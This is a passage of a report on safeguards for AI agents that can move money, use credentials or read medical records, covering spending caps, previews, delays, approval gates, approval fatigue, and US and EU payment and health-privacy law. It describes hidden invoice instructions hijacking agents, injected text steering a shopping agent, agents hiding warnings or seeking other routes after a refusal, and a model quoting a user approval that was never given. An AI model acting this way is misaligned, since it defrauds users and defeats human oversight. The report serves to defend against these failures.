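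where a is the amount per action, r is the number of actions per hour and t is the number of hours until detection. If a hijacked agent sends $500 at a time, 20 times an hour, and the customer notices after three hours, the loss is $500 × 20 × 3 = $30,000. With a daily cap of $1,000, the provider accepts two payments and refuses the other 58, so the customer loses $1,000.

A daily cap resets every day, though. The median time to detection in Manifold's record of incidents is 70 days. An agent that stole $1,000 a day for that long would take $70,000, more than twice the loss in the uncapped example. A second cap of $3,000 in any 30 days would limit this to $9,000. The provider should also tell the customer whenever an agent reaches a cap, since that may be the first sign of trouble.

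A thief can get around a per-account cap by splitting the payments across accounts. If the thief spreads the same 60 payments over 30 accounts, each account sends two payments and stays within its $1,000 cap, but the loss is $30,000 again. In general, a cap of c on each of n accounts guarantees only that the total loss is at most n × c. If one person opened all 30 accounts, the provider can apply the cap to each verified person instead. But the thief might have used one doctored invoice to hijack the agents of 30 honest customers. In that case, the provider could limit how much a new payee can receive from all customers together, though the thief could get around this limit by opening more accounts to receive the money. The provider could also cap an operator's agents as a group, but then an attacker could use up the allowance on purpose and leave honest customers unable to pay.

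The same formula works for records read or messages sent. Microsoft's system can restrict an agent to ten devices and to the time when engineers are dealing with an incident. Any cap sometimes blocks a legitimate action, such as paying $1,400 for a new boiler, so the customer needs a way to raise the cap that the agent can't use.

### Allowed recipients

A provider can limit an agent's payments, emails and file sharing to recipients on a list. This would have blocked the £1,800 payment to the plumber's supposed new account. It also removes many ways to leak data.

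The user has to add each new recipient, which is little work for a household that pays the same ten companies every month but a lot for a sales team. The list is useless if the agent can add names to it. It also doesn't prevent the agent from paying a listed plumber ten times the amount owed, or protect the user if a criminal takes over a listed recipient's account.

### Previews

A preview is the provider's description of what a call would do, such as "Delete 4,120 files, 12 of which changed today". It can expose an agent's misunderstanding before any harm occurs.

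Many approval prompts don't show what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to the problems in 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

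The provider should generate the preview from the call itself, because a hijacked agent may describe a theft as a refund. Building an accurate preview can take a lot of work when an action affects several systems. If the situation changes after the preview but before the action, for example because a colleague adds files to the folder, the provider should cancel the action and show a new preview.

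### Delayed execution

If a provider delays a payment or deletion, the customer has time to cancel it. In the $30,000 example, the customer noticed after three hours, so a 24-hour delay would have prevented the whole loss, but a customer who checks the account once a week would still have lost everything. A delay works only if it is longer than people usually take to notice a problem. After an agent deleted a customer's database, for example, Railway began holding deletions for 48 hours.

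Notice of a pending action should go somewhere the agent can't reach. One competition scenario had an agent mark an urgent email as read and leave it out of its summary, and an agent could hide a bank's warning in the same way. Delays make a service useless for anything urgent. Few plumbers will wait a day to be paid, and delaying a command to close a leaking valve would be dangerous.

### Reversible actions

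Providers can often redesign an action so that users can undo it. A file service can move deleted files to a bin, and a records system can keep the old version of every entry. The agent can then work at full speed, and the user can correct its mistakes afterwards.

An undo period requires the provider to pay for extra storage and to keep data that the customer may want deleted or the law may require it to erase. The period must also be longer than the time it takes to detect the harm. An agent can defeat the safeguard if its token also lets it permanently delete the retained data. An undo period can't reverse some harms, such as a leaked diagnosis.

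### Approval gates

An approval gate stops a tool from acting until a person confirms the action. Some gates also let the person change the request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's service for building agents offers both a plain confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person adjust the details or add context before the action goes ahead.

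The provider should ask the person for approval directly, for instance through its own app, because an agent that relays the approval may make it up. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case where a deletion required the user's explicit approval and the model quoted an approval the user had never written. Anthropic reports that the model worked around restrictions in similar ways in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses.

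An approval should cover only the exact details the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) mentions research on "approval laundering", in which the software carries out a different action from the one the user approved. A refusal should cover more than one call because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents look for another route when a user denies permission. If a customer rejects a transfer to a new account, the provider should also block a smaller transfer or a gift card for the same recipient until the customer says otherwise.

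### Do people catch bad actions?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would reject a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

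This decline is known as approval fatigue, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers protecting their own files, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative to manual approval. Neither fact easily explains the decline during a session, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

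Yan tested people without software backgrounds on a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw few prompts, all in plain language. The results aren't directly comparable, however, because buying an unrequested lounge pass is much less serious than running a dangerous command.

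People can also try hard and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked AI agents' work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but not in ways that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they were about equally confident whether or not they were good at spotting the defects in a task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers a reason why supervision is difficult: users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

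### Approval by two people

Requiring two people to approve an action protects against one person's carelessness or dishonesty. Microsoft's system requires several people to approve each change to its production network, and an agent can't request one.

Requiring two people to approve an action protects less than it seems to if neither pays attention. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions and they work independently, both will miss about 75% (0.864 × 0.864), so together they catch only about 25%. They will catch even fewer if the second approves because the first already has, or if both rely on the same misleading summary. The provider can help by showing each person the full details separately and hiding the other's decision. Two-person approval is also expensive, especially at night, and someone who lives alone may have nobody to ask. It therefore suits companies and hospitals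 better than personal agents.

### Approving every step or only the serious ones

Someone who has to approve every step might as well do the job themselves, and users appear to agree. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off its approval prompts or told it to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. In the study of file damage, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent act without asking. A provider that requires approval for every action may therefore lead customers to stop reviewing actions altogether.

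*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that requiring more approvals can make a system less safe. A reviewer who has already approved 300 harmless actions is likely to let a malicious one through, whereas a reviewer who sees only five requests can read each carefully. This conclusion comes from a model of how people tire, and the paper didn't test it on people.

In Yan's study, asking people for approval less often didn't by itself make them more careful. Another 35 participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the tool asked them about. Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who had banned a type of action never saw a prompt for it. But it can't explain the results on spending, where 31 of the 35 had chosen to be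 asked. Of those 31, 61% approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of the people who saw every prompt. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups were small and not fully random, since Yan recruited some participants only for the rule-setting group.

A better argument for checking every step is that the information needed to judge an action may not be in that action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* observes. A user who approves only large payments will never see 40 small ones to the same stranger. The provider can address much of this problem by asking for approval when a running total passes a threshold, such as $200 to one new payee or 500 customer records in a day.

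Software can check the remaining steps. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A provider could run a similar check on incoming calls, but it would have less information than Anthropic because it doesn't have the user's instructions.

On balance, a provider should require human approval only for rare, serious actions, as some payment products do for purchases. People will sometimes approve the wrong action, so the provider should keep a cap in place even after approval. People may give more thought to a whole plan than to its parts, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the work rather than about safety. Still, if a customer approves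 a plan to pay six named suppliers up to $4,000 in total, the provider can enforce that limit on every later call without asking again.

### Choosing safeguards for each kind of access

A provider can choose among these safeguards by asking, for each action its tool offers, how much harm the action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon someone would notice. It should consider both a single call and the same call repeated until someone notices.

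Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10 when it reviews flagged coding sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale combines severity with reversibility but leaves out how quickly the harm is detected, which determines whether a delay or an undo period helps.

If an action is minor and easy to undo, a log and a generous limit are enough. If it's serious but reversible, the provider should keep the means of undoing it for longer than people normally take to notice a mistake. If it's serious and irreversible but people notice mistakes quickly, a delay can give them time to cancel the action. If it's serious, irreversible and hard to notice, the provider should either leave it out of the agent's tool or require human approval, with two approvers if the action could injure someone. The table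 applies this method to the five kinds of access. Its detection times are rough estimates, which a provider should replace with figures from its own incidents.

| Access | Severity | Can anybody undo it? | When would somebody notice? | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | High, because one can open many systems | The provider can revoke access but can't recover copied data | Often after weeks or months | No export of secrets; the user's approval for each new token; a cap on how many an agent can create |
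| Money | Depends on the amount | Often for card payments, rarely for instant transfers | Hours to weeks | Daily and monthly caps; known payees; a delay or approval for large payments to new ones |
| Medical records | High for both errors and disclosure | Staff can correct an entry but can't undo a disclosure | An error perhaps at the next appointment, a leak perhaps never | Read-only access to one patient at a time; old versions of entries; a clinician's approval for changes |
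| Industrial controls | Up to death | An engineer can reset a value but can't undo the damage | Seconds to hours, which may be too late | Read-only access; fixed ranges for any value an agent can set; two-person approval for dangerous changes |
| Mass messaging | Low for one message, high for a million | No | Minutes, once recipients react | A cap on recipients; a preview with the total; a small first batch, then a delay; two-person approval for emergency alerts |

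These safeguards should not interfere with existing protections, such as the safety trips that shut down a plant when pressure gets too high.

Some tools belong in more than one row. An agent that can read a mailbox can read the password-reset links in it, and could use them to take over the user's other accounts. A mail service should therefore treat those messages as credentials and withhold them from agents by default, even if agents can read the rest of the mailbox.

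## Letting an agent move money

A US consumer who gives an agent access to a bank account usually bears the cost of the agent's mistakes. If a thief steals the login, the bank bears most of the loss, provided the customer reports it quickly. The law is unsettled on who pays when an outsider hijacks the agent. Since October 2026, several of the largest US banks have rewritten their terms to make customers responsible for whatever a third-party agent does, but a contract can't take away rights that federal law guarantees.

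### How Regulation E limits a customer's loss

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, such as debit card purchases, direct debits and transfers through an app, but not most bank wires. If somebody uses a stolen card, password or other "access device" to make an unauthorised transfer, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it.

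| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit for transfers made after the 60 days |

To charge a customer more than $50, the bank must also show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers.

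Suppose a customer learns on Monday that somebody has their banking password. The thief takes $300 on Tuesday and $3,700 on Friday. If the customer calls the bank on Wednesday, they lose $50 and the bank can block Friday's transfer. If they wait until the following Monday, they lose $500 and the bank refunds $3,500. Now suppose the customer instead overlooks a $5 test transfer on a statement. If the thief returns 80 days after the bank sent that statement and takes $4,000, the customer could lose all of it.

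According to the regulation's official commentary, a customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if they write their PIN on the card. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. It also has to investigate a reported error, normally within ten business days, or within 45 days if it credits the disputed amount in the meantime. The Act prohibits any agreement that waives these rights (15 USC 1693l).

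### Whom the customer has let in

The limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer "furnished" with the access device, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. In the commentary's example, a family member or co-worker does more than the customer allowed, and the customer is fully liable for the transfers.

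A password counts as an access device, and the version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May includes usernames and passwords in its definition of the term. So a customer who types a banking password into an agent's settings has furnished an access device, but it isn't clear to whom, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the agent's operator as the person who received the password. Or it could treat the agent as the customer's tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant, in which case the customer would count as starting every transfer. According to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, no court or regulator has yet decided whether an agent counts as an authorised go-between.

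### Three ways to lose $4,000

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay $4,000 to J. Marsh & Sons, a roofing company, and the agent sends the money to J. Marsh, a decorator the customer paid last year. The customer will almost certainly bear the loss, because the bank followed its instructions, and either the customer made the transfer using a tool or someone they had given access made it. The customer can ask the decorator to return the money, or claim against the operator if its terms allow that.

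Now suppose the agent reads the roofer's invoice correctly, but the invoice contains a hidden instruction to pay $4,000 into a criminal's account, and the agent follows it. The bank can argue that this is like a fraudster tricking the customer's bookkeeper. The transfer would fall outside Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer because the customer gave the bookkeeper the password and the bookkeeper made the payment. The bank can add that the regulation wouldn't have protected a customer who paid a forged invoice themselves.

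The customer can compare the hijacking to malicious software on a home computer. If a criminal takes control of the computer and sends money from it, the criminal has started the transfer, and the customer never gave the criminal anything. On this view the customer loses at most $50 if they report it in time. The customer's argument against the bank is stronger if the attacker dictated a payment unrelated to the agent's job than if the agent was tricked into choosing the wrong payee while doing that job. A court may not accept that distinction, though, because the same hidden text can cause either kind of payment.

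In the last case, a thief breaks into the operator's servers, copies the customer's banking login and sends $4,000 to an account abroad. The customer gave access to the operator, not the thief, so the transfer is unauthorised and the limits apply. The customer loses $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, even if the operator took weeks to disclose the break-in. But the 60 days start when the bank sends the statement, so customers who use agents should still check their statements every month.

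### When the operator is itself a payment service

Section 1005.14 of Regulation E can put these duties on a company that doesn't hold the customer's account. It applies if the company issues an access device that the customer can use to reach the account and has no agreement with the bank about that access. Suppose an operator gives its users a payment passcode and collects the money from their bank accounts by direct debit. The regulation's commentary doesn't generally treat the rules of the US direct-debit network as an agreement with the bank, so the operator might have to investigate errors and refund unauthorised transfers itself.

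An operator whose agent types a customer's bank password into the bank's website has not clearly issued anything, so the section probably does not cover the arrangement that worries banks most. An operator that holds users' money in its own accounts is much easier to classify, because Regulation E treats it as a financial institution.

### Credit cards

A US credit cardholder can lose at most $50 to unauthorised use, however late they report it, and many issuers waive even that. So a cardholder whose number is stolen from the operator is better off than a bank customer who notices a theft late.

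But the law defines unauthorised use more narrowly, excluding use by anyone with actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that presents a card the cardholder gave it will look authorised to any shop, so an issuer could use this definition to resist the cardholder's claim after someone hijacks the agent.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never came or weren't what the seller promised, but this doesn't help when the agent ordered the wrong thing. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent had ordered.

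### Business accounts

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Most of their transfers are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted. A business and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the business bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. The business avoids the loss if it proves that the thief was not someone it had entrusted with payments and did not get the means of access from a source it controlled. A court would have to decide whether an agent's operator counts as a source the business controls.

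Banks do not always win disputes over fraudulent payments. In Patco v. People's United Bank (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a construction company over several days. The bank's system flagged the payments as high-risk, but nobody acted on the warnings, and a federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. In Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth (2014), the bank won because Choice Escrow, which lost $440,000, had declined its offer to require two people to approve every payment. A business that turns off two-person approval so that its agent can pay suppliers overnight would be in much the same position as Choice Escrow.

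### European payment law

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, requires companies that act between a customer and a bank to have a licence. A payment initiation provider can start a payment from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and the bank has to accept it even if it has no contract with the provider. An operator whose agent starts bank payments would probably need this licence or a licensed partner. The EU institutions agreed on the outline of new rules in November 2025, but PSD2 still applies.

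If a customer reports an unauthorised payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If the initiation provider was responsible, it compensates the bank. The customer therefore doesn't have to work out which company was at fault when a thief steals access from a licensed operator. The customer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. Giving a password to an unlicensed agent might count as gross negligence, which makes EU law harsher on customers than Regulation E on this point.

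PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must tie the check to the amount and the payee. An agent that has only the password can't complete it, and a code for €180 won't work for €1,800. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. Banks can skip the check for some payments, including many under €30 and those to payees on a list the customer has approved, so an agent could make some of these payments alone.

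Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before a transfer. This check would expose many doctored invoices, provided the warning of a mismatch reaches the customer and not just the agent. Citi (2026) warns its US customers that the receiving bank may rely on the account number alone.

Since October 2024, British banks have normally had to refund customers up to £85,000 for transfers they made themselves because a fraudster deceived them. It is unclear whether this applies when the fraudster deceives only the agent.

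The table shows who would probably bear a loss of $4,000, or the same amount in euros, in each of the three cases.

| | US consumer bank account | US credit card | US business account | EU consumer account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent misreads the instruction** | Customer | Customer, if the seller delivered what the agent ordered | Business | Customer, if they consented to the payment |
| **Outsider hijacks the agent** | Unsettled: the customer loses $4,000, or $50 with a prompt report | Unsettled: the customer loses $4,000 or at most $50 | Probably the business, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | Unsettled, but the bank's position is weak if it skipped strong authentication |
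| **Thief steals the login from the operator** | Bank, except for $50 or $500 | Issuer, except for at most $50 | Often the business | Bank, except for up to €50, unless the customer was grossly negligent |

### What the banks did in autumn 2026

By mid-October, about five weeks after Muse's launch, the largest US banks were restricting agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions, though customers can still share read-only data through some open-banking providers. Bank of America said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. JPMorgan Chase said it would keep outside agents off its systems until its own protective tools were ready.

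A week later, Mills reported that banks were finding unvetted agents inside customers' accounts, and that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users. Banks were preparing "day after" plans for restoring customers' access if something went badly wrong.

The banks then changed their contracts. JPMorgan Chase's website *Terms of use* had already required agents to identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they were human. On 27 October, the bank changed the terms of its digital services to forbid third parties from logging in with a customer's details. Colliander reports that a customer who lets an outside agent in anyway accepts all risks and losses, even when the agent does something unintended. The same day, Bank of America warned customers not to give agents their logins. PNC and Citizens followed in November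 with new terms or notices.

Citi added a section on AI agents to its user agreement in November. Citi cautions customers against using outside agents, and treats whatever such an agent does as authorised by the customer. If the login leaks from the agent to anyone else, Citi treats that person's actions as authorised too. It disclaims any duty to investigate whether an action was valid, even if the action contradicted the customer's instructions to the agent. The agreement's definition of an agent includes software that takes "non-autonomous" action on a customer's behalf, which could cover a password manager.

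The section exempts agents and tools that Citi provides. The customer has agreed to bear the loss if Muse sends $4,000 to the wrong J. Marsh, but the section doesn't apply if Citi's own assistant makes the same mistake. The difference makes sense because Citi can test and correct its own assistant, but it also gives customers a reason to choose the bank's product even if another agent makes fewer mistakes.

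Under new terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Colliander adds that customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that they did so, and produce it if the bank asks. Wells Fargo told American Banker that it can't always see when customers grant or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems.

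PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining how banks assign liability for agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by agents to customers.

### How much of the new terms would survive

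The new terms change little for a consumer whose agent misreads an instruction, because Regulation E already leaves that loss with the consumer. If an outsider hijacks the agent, the law is unsettled on whether the transfer counts as authorized, and the terms support the bank's position that it does. But if a court decides that the hijacker started the transfer without authority, the consumer keeps the protection whatever the terms say.

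Citi's clause on leaked logins is the most open to legal challenge. A thief who steals a password from the operator isn't someone the customer gave access to, and under the commentary the customer's carelessness makes no difference. Citi can call the thief's transfer authorised in its agreement, but 1693l prevents it from using that label to avoid paying a refund. It also can't contract out of investigating a reported error. Colliander notes that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo limit their terms to what the law allows. Citi's section on agents has similar wording, but only in a sentence about the agent's own errors, not the one about leaks.

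Wells Fargo's rule on withdrawing permission is closer to existing law, because Regulation E keeps customers liable for someone they let in until they tell the bank that person is no longer authorized. The bank already used a similar rule for human delegates. The American Banker article quotes Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, who asks what happens if the customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carried on. Under Regulation E, the answer depends on whether the customer told the bank. Switching the agent off in its own app isn't enough, and a customer who has told the bank shouldn't lose protection for failing to keep a screenshot.

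A customer who reads in the terms that they are responsible for a loss may never ask for a refund, even if that term is unenforceable. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### The banks' reasons and their critics

The banks' main reason for the restrictions is security. They often can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and JPMorgan spoke of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent companies so that customers can trace what an agent has moved. A bank that may legally have to refund a payment has good reason to want control over how the payment starts. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and that officials think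 the law may need clarifying.

The banks also have a lot of money at stake. US current accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The economist also warned that losing cheap deposits could reduce lending, a concern the banks themselves have raised with regulators.

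White House adviser David Sacks objected that customers had willingly shared their data. That is a good argument for letting an agent read a balance, but a weaker one for letting it make payments, since the bank may have to refund them. A better objection is that the banks have restricted more than security requires. A bank could let an agent move money only to an account it has verified as the customer's own, perhaps with a cap. A hijacker would gain little from such a transfer, and the customer could earn more interest. If a bank refuses to allow even that once its tools are ready, it is probably trying to keep customers' deposits.

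Wells Fargo could make agents' access to accounts safer by extending the system it already has for human delegates. A customer can give a delegate a separate username and choose between permission to view an account and permission to make transactions. A separate username for an agent would let the bank distinguish the agent's payments from the customer's own.

### The stalled open-banking rule

In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued an open-banking rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with companies their customers had authorised. Banks sued, and the CFPB decided to reconsider the rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing it in the meantime. While that order stands, customers can't rely on the rule to make a bank share their account data with an agent.

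The questions the CFPB reopened included who can act as a consumer's "representative". A narrow definition might exclude most AI companies. Even with a broad definition, the rule would give agents less than PSD2 does, because it covers the information needed to start a payment, such as account numbers, but doesn't require a bank to make a payment that an agent requests.

### What a signed mandate proves

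A bank that accepts agents' payments needs evidence of what the customer wanted. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the operator of the instruction, and the payment service of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

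Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to fill this gap with mandates, records that the parties sign with secret keys. In the design Google published in September 2025, a purchase made while the user is present works as follows.

1. The user asks the agent for a shirt under $30.
2. The shop returns a basket listing the item, price and delivery terms, and signs it. It can't later claim that it offered something else.
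3. The user's device shows the basket. If the user approves, the device signs it with a key stored on the device, which creates a cart mandate.
4. The bank and the card network receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.
5. If anybody changes the item or the price, the signatures no longer match.

If the user won't be there to approve the basket, they sign an intent mandate in advance, such as "a blue cotton shirt, medium, under $30, by Friday". The agent can then buy a shirt that meets those terms. A user who told the agent to search and not buy would not have signed a purchase mandate, so a shop that required one would have refused the order in Fortune's example.

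A valid mandate proves that a particular key signed particular terms, but not that the right person was holding the phone or read the screen. According to Wagman, it also can't show that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives. For instance, a signed limit of $5,000 doesn't stop an agent from booking the wrong weekend. Wagman would add the user's priorities to the mandate, including conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". But somebody has to translate the user's sentence into such conditions, and the translation can be wrong. Fortune's article suggests showing the user the translation before the agent starts.

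An attacker can also manipulate the agent before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on the protocol with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Planted text made the agent promote the attacker's product, and other prompts got it to reveal the user's private data. A user who trusted the agent's recommendation would have signed a valid mandate for the wrong product. The model is old, but a signature wouldn't detect this problem with a newer one either.

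The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require some agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST to find or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. As Fortune's article points out, the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the operator, the shop and the payment service. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

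### Card networks and ChatGPT Wallet

Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for agents in April 2025. In each, the agent receives a token instead of the card number, and the cardholder can limit the agent's spending. American Express followed with its own scheme a year later. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets OpenAI's agents pay merchants by card.

| | Who approves a purchase | Who bears the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing |
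|---|---|---|
| **Visa Intelligent Commerce** | The cardholder, either each time or by setting limits in advance | Depends on the ordinary card dispute rules |
| **Mastercard Agent Pay** | The same, with a token tied to a registered agent | Depends on the ordinary card dispute rules |
| **American Express** | The cardholder, through a registered agent | American Express, which has promised to cover eligible US cardholders for a registered agent's errors |
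| **ChatGPT Wallet** | The user, every time | The user keeps existing card dispute rights, and merchants handle delivery and returns |

American Express's promise is the most useful to a customer whose agent misreads an instruction, because the ordinary rules give them little help. It is also the easiest to withdraw, since no law requires it.

OpenAI's approval rule prevents some wrong purchases and makes it easier to show that the user agreed to the rest. This limits OpenAI's exposure, since a user who approved the wrong flight will struggle to blame the agent. Wagman doesn't expect the rule to last, and doesn't think it should, because an agent that asks every time is "a faster checkout button". Dropping approval seems right for groceries but premature for a $4,000 transfer. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch. If operators start earning money from merchants, Wagman wants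 them to owe users a duty of loyalty like the one financial advisers owe their clients, because a user can't see whether an agent chose a shop for its commission.

### The chip-card precedent

Payment companies have dealt with a similar problem before. US shops were slow to install terminals for chip cards, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. In October 2015, the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit cards used in shops. If a criminal copied a chip card's stripe and used the copy at a shop with no chip terminal, the shop's side bore the loss instead of the card issuer. The issuer still paid if the shop could read chips but the card had none. By Visa's figures, counterfeit fraud fell by more than three-quarters at shops that upgraded, though criminals moved much of their effort online.

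The networks could adopt a similar rule for agents. A shop that accepts an agent's order without a valid mandate would bear the loss if the user disputes the charge. If the shop sends the mandate and the card issuer approves a payment that exceeds it, the issuer would pay. If the dispute is about what the user asked for, an operator that can't produce the user's original instruction would pay. Each company would then have a reason to make the check that only it can make, and the customer would get a refund without waiting for the companies to settle who is liable.

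The comparison works less well for errors of judgement. A terminal either reads a chip or it doesn't, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a hotel 40 minutes from the beach fits a request for a beach holiday. Wagman also doubts that the industry will settle liability by itself, since every company writing the standards would prefer another to bear the loss. The 2015 change worked partly because the card networks could impose it on banks and shops through existing contracts. They have no such power over an operator whose agent logs in to a bank with the customer's password.

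## Releasing medical records to an agent

In the US, a hospital and its records company must protect a patient's record while they hold it. Once they send it to an agent the patient has chosen, the main health privacy law generally no longer applies, and they aren't liable under it for what the agent does next. They usually can't refuse to send the record, because another law penalises unjustified refusals. The rules are less developed for agents that change records, where the main danger is to the patient's health rather than their privacy.

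### Whom HIPAA covers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and hospitals, doctors and other care providers that bill electronically. These are known as "covered entities". HIPAA also applies to their "business associates", companies that handle patient information on their behalf. The company that runs a hospital's records system is a business associate, and so is a vendor whose agent books the hospital's appointments.

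The hospital must sign a contract with the vendor before the vendor receives any patient information. The contract must state what the vendor may do with the information and require the vendor to keep it secure, report misuse and breaches, and return or destroy it when the contract ends, if possible. The vendor must hold its subcontractors to the same limits. If the vendor's agent sends parts of a record to a model that an AI company runs, that company also becomes a business associate and needs a contract. Regulators can fine any of these companies directly, but patients can't sue under HIPAA.

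HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires reasonable efforts to limit patient information to what a task needs. An agent that books appointments needs a name, a phone number and the type of visit, but not a psychiatric history. The rule doesn't apply when one care provider discloses information to another for treatment, when the patient has authorised the disclosure, or when the information goes to the patient. The treatment exception covers disclosures and requests but not a hospital's use of its own records, so the hospital still has to limit what its own agents can see. A patient can give a personal agent their full record, so that agent may face looser limits than the hospital's booking agent.

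HIPAA's Security Rule requires covered entities and business associates to analyse their risks, control access to electronic records and log activity. Their systems must admit only people or software programs with access rights, so the rule applies to agents. But many of its measures are flexible. An organisation can do without encryption, for example, if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable and adopts a suitable alternative.

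In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to remove most of this flexibility and require encryption and multi-factor authentication, with few exceptions. HHS had planned to finish the revision in May 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS now lists the revision as a "long-term action". Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that such projected dates are planning estimates and that the existing rule remains in effect.

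### When the hospital's vendor runs the agent

Suppose Ana's hospital record lists asthma, a penicillin allergy and past treatment for depression. The hospital hires a vendor whose agent reads the record and drafts letters to other doctors. HIPAA covers the record at the hospital, the vendor and any AI company that supplies the model.

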